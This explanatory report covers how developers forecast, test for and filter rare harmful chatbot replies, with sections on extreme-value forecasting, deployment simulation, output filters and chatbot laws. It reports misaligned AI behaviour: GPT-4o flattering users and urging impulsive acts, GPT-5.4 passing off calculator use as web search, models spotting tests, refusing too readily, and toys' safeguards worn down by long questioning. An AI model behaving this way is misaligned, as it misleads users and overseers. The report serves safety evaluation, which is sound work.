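A developer who can't test at the scale of real use may still be able to estimate how a system will behave at that scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with the elicitation probability of a question, the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two questions may both get polite replies in a test even if this probability is one in a billion for the first and one in a thousand for the second. Most of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and a larger set is likely to contain questions with even higher probabilities.

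To forecast how much worse, the researchers convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one question in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, the researchers assume a straight-line relationship:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

They find $a$ and $b$ by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, then solve for a larger $n$:

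$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as floods and record temperatures. The largest values from many kinds of data follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel distribution, which is one of the three.

As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has one of $10^{-5}$. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. On a straight line, it shrinks by another sixth each time the number of questions grows tenfold, to about 4.2 for 10,000 questions and 3.5 for 100,000. The worst question in 100,000 would therefore bring out the behaviour about once in 3,000 replies, although the worst question the developer had tested did so only once in 100,000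 replies.

### How well the forecasts held

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on questions seeking dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological subjects. They generated 100,000 questions for each subject, used a small share as the test, and treated others as the questions users would ask after release. For most of this work, they measured the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of replies.

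Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 questions, based on 900 questions, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all test sizes and models, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Some of the other forecasts must therefore have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000.

Small tests gave the worst forecasts. The average error was a factor of about 100 with 100 questions and a factor of about 22 with 1,000. One or two unusual points can greatly change the slope of a line fitted to only ten. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

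The method did better on multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding shutdown, with an average error of about 15 per cent. The system prompts varied across sales, medicine and other ordinary uses, so these tests were closer to everyday use, but choosing between two listed actions is much simpler than writing a reply. Nobody has shown that the method can forecast unprovoked insults.

None of the forecasts extended more than about 1,000 times beyond the size of the test. A system tested on 100,000 questions would reach that limit in a single day if it received 100 million. Jones and colleagues expect the straight line to continue to billions of questions, but checking this would require generating those questions.

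Even if the worst question has a low forecast risk, the total risk across many questions can be high. If 100,000 questions each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one reply will show it. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk.

Angell and colleagues found a way to measure very small elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. They push a model's activations towards harmful answers, sample answers from this altered model and, as in Transluce's propensity bound, compare how likely each model was to write them. If the altered model is 10,000 times as likely as the normal one to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. Unlike Transluce, they average the ratios themselves rather than their logarithms. They keep the estimate stable by keeping the altered model close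 to the normal one, for example by switching back to the normal model after the first few tokens. With 1,000 samples per request, they mostly matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples.

They also found that innocent rewordings could change a request's elicitation probability by several powers of ten. Measuring one wording therefore does little to predict the result when another person phrases the same request differently, but measurements from many requests can still support a forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training AI agents so that their worst cases are easier to forecast.

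All these forecasts assume that the test questions come from the same source as the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't.

### Published tests and 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compares how Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support, behaved in tests and in use. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI. The team first ran four published sets of test prompts on Ash and on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, repeating each prompt 100 times.

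The results depended heavily on the test. Ash gave harmful replies to 0.4 per cent of the self-harm prompts in a set from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and to 10 per cent when the user added that the request was for a presentation. In two other sets, nearly every reply from every model was safe, so the scores could no longer distinguish good models from slightly better ones. On McBain's 30 questions about suicide, Ash answered directly 11.3 per cent of the time, while the three GPT-5 models averaged between 54 and 68 per cent.

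The researchers then took a random sample of 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. In three of them (0.015 per cent), a user mentioned self-injury and received no crisis resources. They found no such failure involving suicide. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failure rates were far higher in the tests than in use.

That is probably true, but the figures measure different things. Clinicians had rated some of McBain's questions as very low risk, so a direct answer is not necessarily a failure. Ash answered those questions directly only 5 per cent of the time, which suggests it was too cautious. The tests also ran Ash's model alone, whereas real users also had a separate program that checks for signs of risk and displays crisis resources. And most real conversations had nothing to do with self-harm, so this kind of failure could not arise in them.

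By the rule of three, no failures in 20,000 conversations would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.015 per cent. But a judge model flagged only 800 of the conversations as possibly involving suicide or self-injury, and clinicians found that at least 264 of those did not. That leaves at most 536 relevant conversations, so the limit for them is no lower than 0.56 per cent, or about 1 in 180. Clinicians didn't read the unflagged conversations, and Stamatis and colleagues accept that their count of failures is a minimum.

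The real conversations also contained things a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user had made up a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close they felt to it. When the user later wrote only in symbols, the separate warning program missed the code, but Ash's model recognised it and offered crisis resources.

### The programming interface and the app

Stamatis and colleagues sent their test prompts through a programming interface, as most researchers do. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) checked whether ChatGPT gave the same results through that interface as on its public website.

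Researchers held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, divided equally between GPT-4o and GPT-5 and between the programming interface and the chat website. Another model, Kimi K2, played users who were interested in conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania or psychosis. For the website conversations, research assistants had to copy every message across by hand, which helps explain why researchers rarely test through the website. Two people and a judge model then scored each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help.

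GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface (API) as on the website, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. A researcher who tested only the API would have judged the public product too harshly. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and reversed, with the website version behaving slightly worse. So no standard correction can convert API results into results for the public product.

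Each of the four combinations had only 14 conversations, and the two human scorers agreed only moderately. The study also concerned delusion and flattery, not hostility. In Transluce's larger study, the apps showed crisis banners but were not otherwise generally safer than the programming interfaces. Both results could be right, since the studies covered different models and dates, and a company can change what surrounds its model at any time.

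The model can also change while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with those of an August test that used the same programming interface and opening messages. Harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour in August, but by October helpful behaviour was more common by a similar margin. GPT-5 had apparently improved, but a published test result had gone out of date in two months, and a change for the worse could be just as quick.

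### Replaying real conversations

A developer with access to its users' conversations can make its tests much more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a judge model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers measure the same behaviours in real use and compare the results with those from the test.

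This comes close to a direct test for unprovoked hostility, because most of the messages are ordinary requests. The categories include harassment, hate and self-harm, but none is specifically for unprovoked insults.

The researchers compared replayed conversations with OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between one model and the next, replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 12 times, while the usual tests did so 7 times, about as often as guessing would.

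Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many of them barely changed. Its worst error was in predicting how often the model would use web search as a calculator while appearing to look something up. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between their test software and the real product rather than to the choice of conversations.

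Recent models also increasingly show signs of recognising tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations.

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. The resulting predictions for three GPT-5 models were off by a factor of about three on average, which is good for data two or three years old. They were much less accurate for behaviours connected with long tasks and tool use, which are rare in WildChat.

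Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10 per cent chance of including it. The method also tests only one new reply per conversation, so it could miss an attack that depends on several earlier replies from the new model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o that agreed with them far too readily. This is one of the best-documented failures of a released model, and more test conversations would not have prevented it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update flattered people, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The harm was gradual, unlike a sudden hostile reply, but it shows that a company can release a faulty model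 after several kinds of test.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

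OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. Given favorable measurements and contrary impressions from a few people, the company released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was particularly misleading because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model that has learned to win approval will do well when users say which version they prefer. A larger A/B test would only have measured that preference more precisely.

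By Sunday 27 April, a few days of public use and complaints had exposed a problem that none of the tests before release had detected, though some testers had sensed it. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then announced several changes to how it approves models. It would add tests for flattery and treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and false statements as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI had expected this update to be minor, so it also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

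Giving testers' impressions more weight is sensible because a person can notice a fault that nobody has thought to measure, but vague unease will sometimes delay a sound model. The testers noticed the flattery because it affected so many of the model's replies, but a few testers could talk to a model for weeks without seeing a reply that occurs once in a million.

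## What can stop a harmful reply after testing, and what does the law require?

Tests before release miss some faults, so operators also need ways to catch hostile replies while people are using the product. Output filters can block some of these replies, and other precautions limit how many people a fault reaches and how long it lasts.

### Where an output filter sits

An output filter, unlike activation capping, acts only on text the model has already written. The filter may be a list of banned words, a small network trained to recognise abuse, or a second language model given written rules. It scores each reply, and if the score is above a threshold, the software shows a stock message instead.

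In a hybrid assistant, a filter placed directly after the model misses any web passage or template that the software adds later, so the last check should run on the complete answer. That check should also include the user's message, because "Yes, I think you should" is harmless in reply to a question about booking a holiday but could be deadly in reply to a message about suicide.

Timing the filter is harder because most chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 300-token reply takes six seconds, and a filter that waits for the end leaves the user with an empty screen until then. The software could instead hold back only the latest 50 tokens, which delays the text by one second. But the filter then has to assess the reply before it is complete, and an attack can begin with a harmless sentence. If the filter detects the attack late,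 the software can erase the text from the screen, but the user may already have read it.

A spoken reply can't be erased, but a filter could check its complete text before the voice had got past the first few words. A model that writes 50 tokens a second finishes a 60-word answer in under two seconds, while a voice at an ordinary speed takes 24 seconds to read it out. Waiting two seconds before speaking would be safer still, but it would create an awkward pause.

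### What a filter costs

Suppose an assistant generates 10 million replies, of which 100 are hostile. Its filter catches 95 per cent of hostile replies and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. The filter would stop 95 hostile replies, miss 5 and block about 10,000 harmless ones.

Let $c$ be the harm done by one hostile reply, measured in wrongly blocked replies. The filter does more good than harm if:

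$$95c > 10{,}000, \quad \text{or} \quad c > 105$$

Most people would probably accept that exchange, since an unnecessary "I can't help with that" does far less harm than a message urging someone to die. But the 10,000 mistakes will tend to cluster in conversations about grief, illness or abuse, where harmless replies contain the same words as hostile ones and a refusal may hurt most.

The operator of a children's product can set a lower threshold. Suppose the stricter filter catches 99 per cent of hostile replies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. Over the same 10 million replies, it misses only one hostile reply but blocks about 200,000 harmless ones. It stops four more hostile replies than before, and for each of those it wrongly blocks roughly 47,500 more harmless ones. An office worker would soon tire of an assistant that refused one request in fifty, but a toy can offer a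 song instead, and a small child may not notice. However, if a child tells the toy that somebody is hurting them, changing the subject does real damage, so a children's product also needs a prepared reply for such moments.

A narrow rule sometimes works better than a lower threshold. For example, Amazon changed what Alexa+ says when it detects a request for the camera feature in a child's profile.

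### Limiting a fault after release

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users first. If a product sends 100 million replies a day and the new version writes 1 per cent of them, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 replies will appear about ten times on the first day. A fault that occurs once in 10 million replies will appear about once in ten days, and someone still has to notice it. Microsoft's early trial of Bing's chatbot revealed problems in long sessions while access was still limited, and the company responded with its five-turn limit.

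Monitoring means checking live conversations, usually with a judge model. It is worth doing even after careful tests, because tests can misjudge how often a model will misbehave. After releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the model used its browser tool as a calculator, and presented this to the user as a web search, about 20 times as often as the company had predicted. Monitoring programs can also act during a conversation, like the warning program that runs alongside the chatbot Ash. The drawback is privacy, since people tell chatbots things they would not want an employee to read.

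User reports can expose faults that monitors were not set up to detect. When Jianghan posted Yuanbao's insults on RedNote, Tencent had to ask for records of the session before it could investigate. A report button that attached the stored request would have saved that step and kept the user's code off social media. But reports are a poor measure of how common a fault is, because many people close the app without reporting it.

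Rollback means replacing a faulty version with the previous one, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. This works only if the company has kept the old model, its instructions and the surrounding code together. It also doesn't remove hostile text from users' saved chats, where that text can influence the next reply.

### Approved sources and older edits

Operators of scripted assistants can act earlier by choosing what the assistant may read out. A list of approved sources would probably have excluded the local news site that supplied the penny challenge. It wouldn't have prevented Alexa from misquoting Full Fact, because any sensible list would include Full Fact. To prevent those errors, the program has to keep each claim together with Full Fact's verdict on it.

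Wikipedia would be on most lists too, so the assistant needs protection against fresh vandalism. It should use the newest version of a page that stayed in place for at least 24 hours. Yesterday's copy isn't enough, because it may have been saved while the page was vandalized. Wikipedia's volunteers removed both the heartbeat passage and the false report of Sam Altman's death well within a day, so neither would have reached a user under this rule. The operator would also have to replace its saved copies regularly.

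The delay also holds back correct news. If a public figure really died, the assistant would describe them as alive for another day, and a busy page might never have a version that lasts 24 hours. An operator could use a news agency for recent events and apply the delay to subjects such as the cardiac cycle, which seldom change overnight.

### California and New York

California and New York regulate companion chatbots, which are designed to maintain something like a relationship with the user. Under California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), an operator may not offer such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

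SB 243 doesn't require testing before release. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, along with their protocols for responding to suicidal users and for preventing replies about suicide. They don't have to report how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm. A rise in referrals would be hard to interpret, because it could come from more users, more distress or a more sensitive detector.

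Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law exempts bots used only for work such as customer service or technical assistance. It also exempts stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce emotional responses. The Alexa of 2019 would probably have qualified. It is less clear whether Alexa+ does, because it is more conversational.

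The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires an AI companion to have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect a user's expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer that user to crisis services. This duty depends on what the user says, so a chatbot that told a user to die would not trigger it unless the user had expressed something of this kind.

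The full text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) requires operators to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. It does not require operators to test the chatbot or report on it afterwards. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law covers only systems that do all three of the following things, which are remembering earlier sessions, asking emotional questions unprompted and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

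### China's test bank and its rules on human-like AI

China has specified testing in much more detail. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It applies to generative AI services for the public and supports their registration with the authorities.

The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of the state to breaches of privacy. For its reference assessment, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it every month. Assessors draw a sample of at least 1,000 questions for manual checks of the replies and a sample of at least 1,000 for automated checks. In each sample, at least 90 per cent of the replies must be free of all 31 risks.

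To test refusals, the company prepares separate questions, at least 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and assessors use at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second, so a company can't pass by having its model refuse everything.

The overall pass mark is a weak safeguard against encouragement of self-harm. The closest of the 31 categories is endangering someone's physical or mental health, for which the bank needs only 20 questions. With that minimum, a random draw of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include about ten from this category. The model could answer all ten harmfully and still score 99 per cent if it made no other mistakes. The questions are also supposed to be difficult, so a score of 90 per cent doesn't show how often ordinary replies are harmful or whether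 unprovoked abuse is rare.

After release, the standard also requires companies to reassess a model when they make important updates, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and accept complaints from the public. For a model that runs on the user's device, they must check its output with tools such as keyword lists and keep safety logs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

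A second set of Chinese rules covers services that simulate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that the rules have applied since 15 July 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, Article 8 prohibits content that encourages, glorifies or insinuates self-harm or suicide, and "verbal violence" that harms users' dignity and mental health. Article 8 comes closer to banning sudden hostile replies than anything in the two American laws.

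If a user clearly expresses an intention to self-harm, the provider must offer help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. An earlier draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in extreme cases, but the final version does not.

Providers must assess a service's safety and send the assessment to the provincial internet regulator when they launch the service, when they change it substantially and when it passes 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) interprets the launch requirement as a duty to assess before launch. The assessment covers matters such as training data, emergency measures and complaints, but the rules don't set a number of test questions or a pass mark. If a violation endangers life or health and causes harm, the fine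 is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000). That is very little for a large company, but the authorities can also order it to stop the service.

| | Testing before release | Protocol for users in crisis | Reporting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | No | Yes, and it must also cover the chatbot's own output | Yearly from July 2027: referrals and protocols |
| New York, companion law | No | Yes | No |
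| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Yes, with minimum numbers of questions and pass marks | No general protocol; counselling services need protection suited to the risk | No regular report; monitoring, complaints and reassessment after major updates |
| China, rules on human-like AI | Yes, a safety assessment without a fixed test | Yes, including contact with a guardian or emergency contact | New assessments after major changes or growth; yearly official review |

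None of these rules was in force when Gemini told the student in Michigan to die, and most of them might still not cover a similar message today. New York's definition would exclude a chatbot that doesn't ask emotional questions unprompted. China's rules on human-like AI exempt educational services and work assistants that involve no continuing emotional interaction. California's law is the most likely of the three to apply, because a general chatbot that can also keep someone company isn't used only for technical help, but a court would have to decide. The Chinese standard, which covers ordinary chatbots, was already in effect when Yuanbao insulted Jianghan.

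### AI toys

The strictest American measures concern toys that contain chatbots. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, first included AI toys in its annual pre-Christmas report on dangerous toys in 2025. One toy it tested, a teddy bear called Kumma, gave sexually explicit answers when it ran on GPT-4o. Its maker, FoloToy, suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. FoloToy resumed sales after a week, with upgraded filters, according to Knutsson's *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare*.

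A week is a short time to repair and retest a children's product, but when PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, it found that Kumma had improved, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*.

Two other toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the $120 panda listed ten places in a house to look for knives.

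Testers drew out most of these replies. In KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, R.J. Cross, a co-author of the PIRG report, said it took extended questioning to get past the safeguards. The bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. WPXI's *Amazon pulls AI toys until proven safe* (2026) describes a reporter's test in which a toy first refused to say where the matches were and later answered. These are not sudden hostile replies, and they don't show how often a child would hear one.

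Some of the evidence is closer to ordinary play, however. PIRG wrote, in a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), that one toy in its first round of tests introduced sexual ideas the testers had not brought up. Common Sense Media, which reviews products for families, tested five toys, and all failed. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children’s AI toys and tightens rules for sellers* reports that most of the toys refused direct questions about sex or violence, but some discussed sex or acted out violent scenes during pretend play. Children are more likely to spend half an hour playing pretend with a toy than questioning it about sex.

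Cross said that the panda and the bunny began by treating the user as a child but lost track of this as the conversation went on. This suggests their safeguards depended largely on instructions in the context, which lose influence as other text accumulates. A separate filter that checked every reply for sexual content should work as well after forty minutes as at the start. The panda also had a long-term memory, and turning the toy off and on did not restore its safeguards, so a younger child could inherit the context of an older sibling's conversation. Bing's turn limit worked by clearing the context, but a toy with stored memories needs a way to clear those too.

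After PIRG shared its findings, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for the toys it had criticised. On 23 November more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling children's AI toys altogether. By 2 December Amazon had removed most of them, according to an announcement by the child-safety group Fairplay (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*). Amazon said that brands selling such toys "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements". The policy also applies to toys whose AI features parents can switch off.

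Two states have gone further than Amazon. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that California will impose a four-year ban on the manufacture and sale of certain chatbot toys for children under 16, starting in January 2027. New York's five-year ban covers toys for children aged 12 and under and begins in February 2027.

TechRadar's *Acknowledges that AI toys for kids is a dangerous wild west* notes that Amazon has not explained how it will test the toys it approves. When Clemson researchers tested Alexa certification, Amazon's reviewers usually heard fewer than three replies from each skill. Both the panda and the bunny would probably have passed a check that short. To catch them, a reviewer would have to talk to each toy for at least 40 minutes, include some pretend play, and then switch the toy off and start again.
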